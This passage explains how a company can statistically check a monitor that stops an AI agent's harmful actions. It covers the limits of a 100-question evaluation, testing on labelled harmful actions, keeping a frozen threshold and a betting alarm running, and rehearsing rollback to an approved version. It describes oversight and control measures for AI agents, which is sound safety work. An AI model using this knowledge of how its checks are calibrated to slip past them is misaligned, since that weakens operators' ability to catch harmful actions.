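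A small evaluation also gives only a loose guarantee. With 100 fresh questions and a target of 10% misses, the method could guarantee only that the true miss rate was at most 17.5%, with 98.75% confidence. The example company's target of 0.5% is too low to verify with 100 ordinary actions. The company could instead test the agent on 100 labelled harmful actions and require it to stop about as many as the approved version does.

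Their method does not cover recovery after an alarm, so the company has to plan for it itself. To resume cautiously, the company can start from the approved version, let τ fall but not rise for the first month, and keep the frozen threshold and the betting alarm running without a restart. The company should also rehearse the rollback. An engineer can restore last quarter's version on a separate copy of the system and check that it makes the same decisions on the frozen test cases as it did then.
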